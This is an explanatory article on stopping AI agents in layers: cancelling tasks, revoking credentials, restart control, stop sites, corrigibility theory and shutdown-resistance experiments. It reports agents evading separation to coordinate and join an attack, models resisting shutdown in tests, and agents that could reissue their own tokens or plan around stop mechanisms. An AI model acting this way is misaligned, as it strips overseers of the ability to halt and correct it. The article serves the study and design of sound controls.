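# Stopping AI agents in layers: halting output, cancelling tasks, revoking authority, controlling restart and preventing bypass

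## What does it mean to stop an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out multi-step tasks through other software. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages and, in some companies, moves money. A chatbot produces only text, so closing the window is usually enough to stop it. An agent has several working parts, often on machines owned by different companies, and most keep running when one stops. In public debate, people tend to speak of a "kill switch", a term from machinery. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, says that a factory has one big switch, while for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

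### How an agent acts

An AI agent is built around a model, the trained network that produces its output. To use a tool, such as a function that makes a payment, the model produces a structured request containing the tool's name and the details it needs, such as the payee and the amount. Ordinary software, the agent program, carries out the request. The model cannot send an e-mail or pay an invoice itself. It "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models.

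The program and the model work in a loop. The program sends the model the task and a list of available tools, and the model returns a request to use one. The program runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The model then returns either another request or a final answer. AWS's *Tool use*, the equivalent guide for Amazon's cloud platform, describes the same division of labour.

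To act on a bank's system or a mail server, the agent program must also prove that it has permission. It does so with a credential, which can be a password, a key or a token (a string of characters that the other system accepts as proof). The model emits a request, the agent program executes it with the credential, and the other system changes its records. A stop can prevent the action only if it arrives before those records change.

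*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that even output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a program executes it. That program is conventional software, which people can stop by conventional means such as closing an account or cutting a connection. (Whether models do produce such output is the question of shutdown resistance, discussed later.) The argument is sound but harder to apply to a working system than to a diagram because, as Perez also notes, several programs usually share the job of executing output. One drives the model, others connect it to tools, and the services behind those tools run their own software.

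Some of that software may belong to the model's provider. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, where one request can trigger several searches before the customer's program receives any answer. The customer's program doesn't run those searches, so stopping the program and stopping the searches are separate actions.

### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent's model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the provider's servers and the company reaches it over the internet. The agent program runs on a rented cloud server and holds two tokens, one for the bank's payment interface and one for an e-mail account. It has launched two sub-agents to do parts of its task. One compares invoices with purchase orders, and the other writes to suppliers. Every night, a scheduled job starts the program again to process newly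 approved invoices.

The finance manager sees that an account number looks wrong and orders a stop. By then, 40 payments are waiting in the queue, the program has sent 3 to the bank, and 1 e-mail has gone out telling a supplier that its money is on the way. Each queued payment is a complete instruction that needs nothing more from the model. If the order reaches only the model, the rest of the system is in the following state.

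| Part | Where it is | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Rented server | It works through the 40 queued payments |
| Bank and e-mail tokens | Held by the program | They open both accounts to any software that presents them |
| Two sub-agents | Rented server | They finish tool calls already under way |
| Nightly job | The server's scheduler | It starts the program again tonight |
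| Stored memory | Rented server | The wrong account number carries over into the next run |
| 3 payments, 1 e-mail | The bank, a supplier's mailbox | Their fate no longer depends on the agent |

This problem is not limited to payments. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve, transmit or exercise an agent's authority, including child processes, queue records, timers, delegated credentials and webhooks (addresses that an outside service calls when an event occurs). In one of their examples, the cancellation is reported as successful, the operator revokes the original token, and the local process exits. But a queue had already accepted a message, and a worker on another machine goes on to act on it. The operator could correctly observe all three events and still be wrong to conclude that the work had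 stopped.

Memory is the easiest part to overlook because it does nothing by itself. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran a smart-home service in which a planning agent issued a device schedule with one corrupted entry. After an assistant read the schedule, the error passed from each turn of conversation to the next through shared memory. When an alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had begun work, 7 faulty lamp commands had typically gone out and 13 more were still to come. Blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of the 13, since the assistant no longer needed it. A wrong account number in an agent's memory would spread the same way and could do more harm than a lamp switched on by mistake.

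An agent can go quiet before its work is over. In Anthropic's service for running agents, a session can have the status "idle" while a workflow it started is still open, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*.

### Five layers of stopping

The controls such a system needs can be grouped into five layers. These layers only organize controls that engineers already know, and no standard prescribes exactly these five.

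An *output stop* halts the production or delivery of new model output. For instance, OpenAI's *Background mode* documents a command that cancels a response while the model is still producing it. The agent program still has any requests the model already emitted and can go on executing them, so the 40 payments can still go through.

An *execution stop* cancels running and queued tasks, including those of sub-agents. It would empty the payment queue and end both sub-agents, but the tokens would stay valid and the nightly job would stay on the schedule.

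A *privilege cutoff* removes the credentials and permissions that let the agent act on other systems. For example, once a bank stops accepting the agent's token, it refuses the agent's new payment requests. The agent may keep running and retrying, and a payment the bank accepted earlier may still go through.

*Restart control* is the set of rules and mechanisms that keep a stopped system stopped until an authorised party releases it. In the example, it has to block the nightly job. Restart control is easy to leave out because it doesn't end anything already running, but an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what can happen without it. During internal tests of hacking ability, agents that the company meant to keep separate turned a shared software repository into a message board. Halting the experiments and wiping the repository ended those runs but did not keep new ones from doing the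 same. Zhan and colleagues report that within two days newly started agents had built another board, and about 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Anti-bypass* measures keep an agent from disabling a stop, avoiding it or restoring its own authority. For example, if a program can issue itself a new bank token, revoking the old one does not end its access. Anti-bypass measures protect the other four layers but do not cancel tasks or revoke permissions themselves. Without this protection, the other layers work only as long as the agent does not work around them.

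Other authors divide the subject differently, usually because they have a different purpose. Perez, a lawyer asking who controls what, counts six stop sites, the places where someone can stop an agent, from the model down to the power supply. Zhan and colleagues, who built a working system, give it six switches, three that hold something temporarily and three that revoke something permanently. Zhu and Wang mention a scheme called Bounded Agent Closure, which sorts the evidence that an agent has stopped into four categories: authority, execution, commitment and operational state. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, would have the Secretary of Homeland Security publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems.

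The layers don't have to be applied in a fixed order. With a wrong account number in circulation and 40 payments waiting, the finance manager might well revoke the bank token first and deal with the queue afterwards.

### Pausing, cancelling, revoking, shutting down, withdrawing

The word "stop" covers several acts that leave a system in quite different conditions, and an operator who orders one may get another.

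Pausing suspends work and keeps its state so that the work can resume. Many agent frameworks, the software kits programmers use to build agents, offer a pause in which a person approves or rejects an action before it happens. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks, five of which have such a pause. In all five, the pause held back only its own branch of the work, while an action running in parallel went ahead. A person who then clicked "reject" could be rejecting something that had already happened. Khan's test programs were minimal and built to expose the fault. On more natural customer-service tasks, the fault did not appear because the models made their changes one at a time.

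Cancelling is meant to end a task for good, but in most agent software it is only a request. The Ruby software kit for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, sets a signal that long-running tools check periodically so that they can exit early. It does not forcibly terminate a tool's code, so a tool that never checks will run to the end. According to Zhu and Wang's analysis, an acknowledged cancellation therefore shows that the receiving system accepted or attempted the change, but not whether the underlying work has stopped. Interrupting an agent is weaker than cancelling its task. Anthropic's *Session event stream* lists a command that stops an agent in the middle of its work, but archiving or deleting the session takes a separate operation.

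Revoking an agent's authority means taking away its permissions, which can be done without touching a running process. How far a revocation reaches depends on the design. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes revocation that invalidates every credential derived from the revoked one, down the whole chain of sub-agents. Zhu and Wang warn against assuming that revocation always works this way, because a token may already have been used to create another token or to authorise a job that won't check the original token again. If the supplier agent's main program lost its access, a sub-agent with its own derived token might still be able to write to suppliers.

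Shutting down, the most tangible of the five acts, means ending a process or switching off a machine. This can be very simple for a company that controls the servers. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that locally "you literally unplug a cable". But ending one process does not show that any other has stopped. The term is also loose in legal drafting. The AI Kill Switch Act lists stopping inference (running a trained model to produce output), terminating users' access, suspending particular accounts and shutting down as separate capabilities, but does not define shutting down.

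Withdrawing a model from service takes it away from all its customers, not just one agent. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after the U.S. government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from them. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* uses "withdrawal" more narrowly, to mean keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. It uses "recall" for taking a system out of service, or disabling its use, after deployers (the organisations that use it) already have it. Anthropic's action in June was closer to a recall. For the supplier agent, either measure would amount to an output stop imposed from outside, because its next call to the model would fail but its program, tokens and queue would remain.

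None of these acts can undo an action that has passed what Khan calls the commit point, the moment after which a tool can no longer revoke its own action. The e-mail passed it on leaving for the supplier's mailbox. The status of the 3 payments is less clear. They may be in-flight actions, sent but not yet finished, or the bank may have completed them already, and the agent's own records may not show which. In a safe state, the stopped system does no further harm and leaves no dangerous half-finished work behind. Halting the program and emptying the queue are not enough to achieve this. Somebody still has to find out from the bank which of the 43 payments went through, because otherwise the staff who take over by hand may pay some suppliers twice.

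## Why is one stop button not enough?

A finance manager with 40 payments in the queue and a wrong account number in circulation would probably prefer one red button to five layers of controls. There is a good case for the button, because it gives a frightened person one thing to find and press, and it works for people who have no special permission and don't know how the machine runs. Perez notes that ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, describes a function that "a single human action" sets off and that overrides everything else.

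A stop button also works quickly. The campaign group ControlAI argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that AI has nothing like the emergency off-buttons on factory equipment. A developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down.

A stop button works on a simple machine once someone presses it. In July 2026 an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, trapped a rider, and someone used the stop button to halt it within about two minutes. Five months earlier, the same escalator had caught a man, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He later died. After that accident, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, though two accidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference.

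A stop button may be enough for some AI systems. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall that local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident that have happened so far, though he called doing the same worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do". Even Perez, who thinks the phrase "kill switch" misleads lawmakers, wants the law to require a manual control on physical equipment that an agent operates. His example is an oven that overheats under an agent's control while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that boiling such an interconnected set of technologies down to a single switch is "reductive", though whether that criticism is fair depends on the system.

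### Four patterns of stopping

Perez compares how engineers and lawmakers have dealt with stopping escalators, process plants, railways and AI agents. Each of the last three has a problem that escalators lack, but he does not rank the four strictly by difficulty, since plants and railways are hard to stop for different reasons.

A stop button works unusually well on an escalator because anyone nearby can see the danger, and the stopped steps still work as a staircase. But an emergency stop is abrupt enough to hurt riders, so escalators slow down gradually for routine stops.

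Cutting the power at a chemical plant can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Plants therefore shut down in an order that engineers work out in advance. Stopping an agent can also cause harm if it interrupts two steps that belong together. If the supplier agent halts after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the next run may pay it again.

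A halt can also remove something that was keeping the rest of the system safe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

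A train that stops on a railway becomes an obstacle for the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, fixing small explosive charges to the rail. When the next train set them off, its driver had to stop and then go forward with caution. If no further signal came, the driver had to treat that as a danger signal. Engineers call this design fail-closed, meaning that a lost signal blocks action instead of permitting it.

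A stop spreads along the line, so several people share the power to order one, and everyone it affects has to be told. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track, although the alarm had worked as designed. Similarly, if only the supplier agent's payments stop, the sub-agent that writes to suppliers may go on promising them money.

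An AI agent can present all these difficulties at once, and it may also act against the halt. A train resists stopping only through its momentum, but an agent can retry a refused request or look for another tool. Ordinary persistence at a task is enough to cause this, even without a wish to survive. A capable model could also plan around a stop mechanism it knows about.

It is uncertain how often AI systems resist being stopped outside the laboratory. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents and found only two in which a system did so. One involved a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, possibly without any plan. The small number is weak reassurance because only about a tenth of the incidents involved agents of any kind. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed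 to evade them.

### Six places to halt an agent

A designer adding a stop button to an agent would first have to decide what to connect it to. The table lists what a halt at each of Perez's six stop sites achieves and what it misses.

| Stop site | What a halt achieves | How activity continues | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no new output | The program carries out requests it already has | The model's provider |
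| Tool interfaces | The agent loses access to a tool | The program retries, picks another tool or finds another route | The company using the agent |
| The program's server | The agent program stops running | The program starts again on another machine | That company or its cloud host |
| The model's servers | The model answers no requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already sent | The model's provider |
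| The processors | The model loses the chips it runs on | Export controls limit who can acquire chips, not what installed chips do | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | Equipment on that supply goes dark | Machines elsewhere keep running | The utility or data centre |

The program and the model usually run on servers belonging to different firms. If the finance manager's company shuts down its rented server, the model stays available to its other users, but if the provider shuts down the model's servers, it cuts off its other customers too. Of the six sites, the company can act directly only at the tool interfaces and the program's server, and it has to persuade someone else to act at the others.

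Methods further down the table do not stop an agent more completely. Cutting the power, for example, stops only the work on machines that lose electricity. It may also corrupt the logs that investigators would need to reconstruct what the agent did, including the company's own record of payments sent.

After the OpenAI incident of July 2026, Perez added a possible seventh site to the original six, the channel through which agents communicate. In that incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through the shared repository, which they were supposed to read but not change. Closing such a channel might keep agents from working together, but it would leave them all running.

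Each site also offers a choice between narrow and broad measures. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, point out that an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. A broader measure is likely to disrupt more people uninvolved in the incident, while a narrow one works only if somebody knows where to apply it. If a known customer is misusing a commercial model, blocking that customer's access may be enough. If an agent has escaped its test environment without the operator noticing, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that several broad measures might be necessary, with the people who control them acting together. Whoever gives the order has to find out where the incident comes from, which measure would do the least damage, who controls it and how to reach them.

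### Effects that outlast the halt

All six sites lie on the path by which an agent produces new actions. Stopping the agent at any of them does not undo an action that has already passed the commit point, because the action's results are stored elsewhere, such as in a bank's ledger, and remain after the agent stops.

Reversing a completed payment takes a new action, because somebody has to ask the bank or the supplier to return the money, and either may refuse or take weeks. Revoking the agent's bank token can make payments harder to undo, because the agent program can no longer cancel them. The staff therefore need their own access to the account.

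Perez describes an extreme hypothetical case in which an agent that allocates electricity diverts it to its own computation, shutting down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take several days to recover, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. Only measures taken before the stop could help. Perez suggests a compulsory delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and a deleted file would stay recoverable for a while. He would limit the delay to actions dangerous enough to justify it, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous.

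### The arithmetic of layers

Any one method of halting an agent leaves gaps, so it is natural to add more. How much this helps depends on whether the methods tend to fail together, as an example with invented numbers can show.

Suppose that three layers each have the power to prevent a bad payment, and that each fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one layer makes the failure of another no more likely, the chance that all three fail is

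0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that, 2% of the time, a single cause defeats all three at once. Perhaps all three controls run on the same server, and it crashes. In the remaining 98% of cases the layers fail independently, as before. The total is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%.

The risk is now about 21 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The next table compares three ways to improve the system.

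| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three layers with a 2% shared cause | 2.1% |
| A fourth layer of the same kind, with the same weakness | 2.01% |
| Three layers, with the shared cause cut to 1% | 1.1% |
| A fourth layer that fails half the time but escapes the shared cause | 1.05% |

The independence of the layers matters more than their number. Adding a poor fourth layer somewhere else halves the risk, while adding a good one on the same server barely changes it.

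Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10 will all fail together 1 time in 10 billion if they are independent, but 1 time in 10 if they always fail under the same conditions. The paper is about methods for making AI systems behave safely, but the same mathematics applies to stop controls. Dung and Mai compared seven such methods against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses overlap. They also argue that researchers should often favour a less reliable method over a more reliable one if its failures are less correlated with the rest, which is the point of the last row in the table.

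Shared causes are common. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Such an attack can reach any protective layer that runs on software, but it can't reprogram a mechanical relief valve or a containment wall. In the supplier example, one fault in the agent program can defeat three layers if the program can edit the nightly schedule, issue itself new tokens and change the stop service's settings.

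People can be a shared cause too. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, several alarms sounded in the control room, but the staff put them down to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The release of toxic gas killed four workers. However many layers a system has, they are not independent if they all wait for the same person to recognise the danger.

The calculation also assumes that any one layer would be enough. That is true of the 40 queued payments, because either emptying the queue or revoking the bank token would prevent them. But to stop the whole agent, including the payments, the e-mails and tonight's scheduled run, the company needs several measures to all work. If it needs three, and each works 90% of the time independently of the others, all three work only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so the stop is incomplete in about 27% of cases. Each additional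 required measure makes a complete stop less likely. Most of the gaps at the six sites involve this need for several measures, because a halt at one site usually doesn't stop what continues at another.

### When extra layers make things worse

Critics of layered controls can argue that each added layer brings complexity, delay and false confidence. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that accidents are a normal feature of tightly coupled systems, in which one failure quickly spreads to other parts. Perez accepts that this also applies to stopping arrangements, and that every part of them can fail.

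Stopping an agent takes longer when more organisations are involved. Containing the Conficker worm, which began to spread across the internet in 2008, required voluntary cooperation between antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers. One participant later said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". An agent that makes a payment every few seconds could complete all its queued payments before such a group had arranged its first call.

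Adding more places to order a stop also gives attackers more people to impersonate. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. The system therefore needs to check who sent a stop order, and that check takes time and can break.

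False confidence is harder to measure. Perez cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that such policies legitimize the algorithms by relying on oversight that people cannot provide. A company could likewise trust five stop controls on a diagram too much, especially if it has never used them together.

These objections are strongest when the layers share a server, an account or a person, or when several firms have to act in turn before anything stops. An extra layer then adds work but little protection. For an overheating oven, a plain wall switch is better than a layered system. The objections are weaker when each layer can act without waiting for the others and fails independently of them. Such a layer still needs upkeep and can also cause a mistaken stop, but its failure does not disable the rest.

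A company can also keep the single button and have it trigger every layer. One command could cancel the queue, revoke both tokens and disable the nightly job, so that the finance manager has only one thing to do. But if that command did not go through, nothing would stop, so each layer would still need a separate control that works without the button.

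## Will an AI system obey an instruction to stop?

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. If the finance manager types "cancel all payments" and the supplier agent complies, it requests no new payments, withdraws the queued ones and tells its two sub-agents to stop. Nobody has to find the server or revoke a token. But this works only if the agent's model follows the instruction, and the model may be the part that has gone wrong.

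Shutdown resistance is behaviour by an AI system that prevents or delays its own shutdown. It can arise without a fear of death or a programmed urge to survive. A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee fails if somebody switches it off on the way, so a robot that plans well enough has a reason to prevent that. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The same reasoning applies to a system whose goal is to cure cancer or pay invoices. Theorists have spent more than a decade asking how to build a machine without that incentive.

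### Corrigibility

Nate Soares and colleagues set out the property they were after in *Corrigibility* (2015). As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates their conditions, a corrigible agent does four things:

1. It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break.
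4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

Obeying an instruction to stop is not always enough, because a supplier agent that stops on command may have launched a sub-agent that won't. Most later work addresses a narrower problem, which *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement makes the problem hard, since an object that does nothing would meet the other two.

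A corrigible agent is not necessarily beneficial, because an agent that obeys every stop order will also obey foolish ones. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a proof that an agent can have either property without the other.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would leave its own off switch alone. In the game, a robot moves first and has three choices: act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. The robot aims to benefit her but is uncertain how much the action is worth to her.

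Take a batch of payments worth +10 to the company if the account numbers are right and −10 if they are wrong. The agent puts the chances at 0.6 and 0.4. Its choices have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a faultless human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is the best option because the manager lets the good batch through and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The agent learns from the manager's decision, and a rational decision-maker can't expect to do worse by having that extra information. The argument fails if the agent treats her as a random hazard, like lightning, because it would then learn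 nothing about the payments from being switched off.

Real managers make mistakes. Suppose she errs with probability *e*, whichever kind of batch is in front of her. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This beats acting at once, which is worth 2, only when *e* is below 0.4, the agent's own chance of being wrong about the batch. With these payoffs, the threshold always equals that chance, as long as the agent estimates that the action is more likely to be good than bad.

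| Agent's confidence that the batch is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Deferring pays while the human's error rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | below 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | below 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | below 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | never |

The bottom row contains the standard objection. An agent that is certain of its goal and of what serves it gains nothing by deferring, and it loses whenever the human errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this and don't regard it as always bad. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also consider a milder kind of human error, which becomes rarer as the stakes rise. Still, in this model, an agent that has become very sure of itself has little reason to defer to a human, even though it may be wrong.

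The result has other weak points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had flagged that if the agent can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes up this problem. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) describe another in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Developers commonly train models by making people choose the better of two answers, even when a person finds them impossible to compare. Her forced choices then vary from one day to the next, which makes her look irrational to the agent. In the payment example, this training method inflates the agent's estimate of *e*.

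Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises the most practical objection. CIRL is the theory behind the off-switch game. People want a shutdown button in case the programmers have made a serious mistake, but an agent that defers only because they specified its beliefs and goals correctly could then fail to defer. Carey would prefer a shutdown module that is small and simple enough to verify, and that still works when the rest of the system is badly specified.

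### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a worker switches the robot off and brings it inside. The robot then collects less reward on its outdoor trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although its owners wanted the boxes brought in.

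Whether interruptions distort what an agent learns depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it, so an interruption needn't distort the estimate. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, including one forced by an operator, so interruptions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible by their definition and that a small change makes Sarsa so too. They assume that the agent cannot block the interruption and has enough uninterrupted experience to learn from. Their proofs describe the agent's behaviour in the long run, so they don't establish how it will respond the first time someone stops it.

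### Why useful agents may care about the button

Thornley proves three theorems about the agents he wants to avoid building. He says an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it acts as though it does, so the theorems don't require a machine to have feelings about shutdown.

According to the first theorem, an agent that cares whether its button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press, depending on which it prefers. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, chooses actions that make its preferred outcome more likely, and is not averse to the act of tampering with the button.

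An agent that didn't care when it was shut down might have no reason to influence the shutdown button, but his second theorem makes such an agent unlikely. For example, an agent that discovers facts might have a short run or a long one, and in either it can discover between 0 and 5 facts and prefers more to fewer. That makes 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are consistent and it can rank any two outcomes, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, so it has a reason to influence the button in at least 30. The third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes accept a loss now to control the button later. More patient agents will accept larger losses, but patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

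Thorstad objects that the theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that the human has seen a danger, and an agent with any regard for human wishes will not treat obeying and defying it as equally good. Thornley replies that developers can't be confident of training a strong and general enough aversion to defying such requests.

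Thorstad disputes the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would lead to existential catastrophe, and he is probably right that the theorems alone don't establish it. But the finance manager is also concerned about much smaller harms. An agent that would stop to avoid a catastrophe can still disobey an instruction to stop and pay 40 wrong invoices.

### Three proposals

Thornley's own solution drops the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one. If it resists, it wastes effort and makes only 0 or 2, but it raises the chance of the long run from 10% to 90%. The expected number of paperclips is 0.9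 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for allowing shutdown and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for resisting, so an agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. Thornley's agent compares short runs with short runs and long runs with long runs. Allowing shutdown produces more paperclips in both comparisons, so the agent doesn't resist, even though its goal is useless to anyone.

This assumes that resisting always requires the agent to give something up, which Thornley thinks is nearly always true. His exceptions include an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. The proposal also assumes that developers can train the pattern into an agent by rewarding it less for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. This training has worked in small simulated grids where an agent collects coins.

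Thorstad uses those grids to show what the agent loses. Even if pressing a button would extend the game and give access to many more coins, the agent still chooses at random between a short game and a long one, and its loss grows without limit as the number of coins increases. Thornley answers that his agents can still take less now for more later, provided they ignore their influence on how long they will run. Other critics, John Wentworth and David Lorell, argue that agents with gaps in their preferences end up playing strategies that are worse than an available alternative whatever happens. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems to the contrary, and Thornley points out that an agent can avoid such strategies by making a plan and sticking to it.

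Benavoli and colleagues would put the stop command above everything else by giving every option two scores, one for following the stop instruction and one for the task. The agent compares the task scores only if the instruction scores are equal, so no amount of finished work can make up for disobedience. A large bonus for obeying wouldn't guarantee this. If obeying earned 100 points and each finished task earned 10, an agent that could finish 11 more tasks by ignoring the command would ignore it, and raising the bonus would only raise the number of tasks needed. If the human has told the agent to keep running, shutting down also counts as disobedience. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses the same kind of ranking and gives a high place to preserving access to the off switch.

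An absolute rule can be absurd when its terms are vague or its consequences uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot under an absolute rule against killing might never drive. Benavoli and colleagues think "shut down when told" avoids this problem because it is fairly clear, provided that the surrounding equipment can bring everything to a safe state. They assume an agent that maximises expected utility, and they leave open how to build the ranking into a working system. The agent also has to recognise the command as genuine, which matters a great deal in experiments.

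*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a design in which the agent's main goal is to be switched off. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, environments that restrict what software can reach, and the off switch lies between the inner wall and the outer one. An agent too weak to break the inner wall can't reach the switch, so it pursues its secondary goal, which is the work people want. A dangerously capable agent breaks through and switches itself off. The designers might, for example, set up a public website where a single visit triggers shutdown, so an agent that gained unrestricted web access would immediately end its own run.

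According to Conitzer, a proof of safety would require every dangerous capability to come with an easier way to reach the switch, and capabilities to grow gradually enough for developers to test a system that can escape but isn't yet dangerous. That system must press the switch at once, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. The condition on developers looks the least likely to hold because, as Conitzer recognises, a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a strong commercial reason to thicken the inner wall. The scheme would also be little help to the finance manager, since it responds to how capable an agent is rather than to her instructions.

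### What models do when told to stop

Present-day models have to be tested because they are not the idealised maximisers that the theorems describe. In the experiment that has drawn the most attention, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems (*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, 2026). Partway through, each model received a warning that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

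The rate of shutdown resistance depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they explained that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% when they gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

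A system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions and normally takes precedence over the user's messages. Benavoli and colleagues note that most models were also more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for a company, because the system prompt is the natural place for such a rule.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that models resisted shutdown because they were confused about the instructions. In their 2025 follow-up on three leading models, resistance disappeared once the instructions explained that the way to shut down was to continue to the next problem. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them. If the models had a strong drive to survive, that explanation should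 have increased their resistance.

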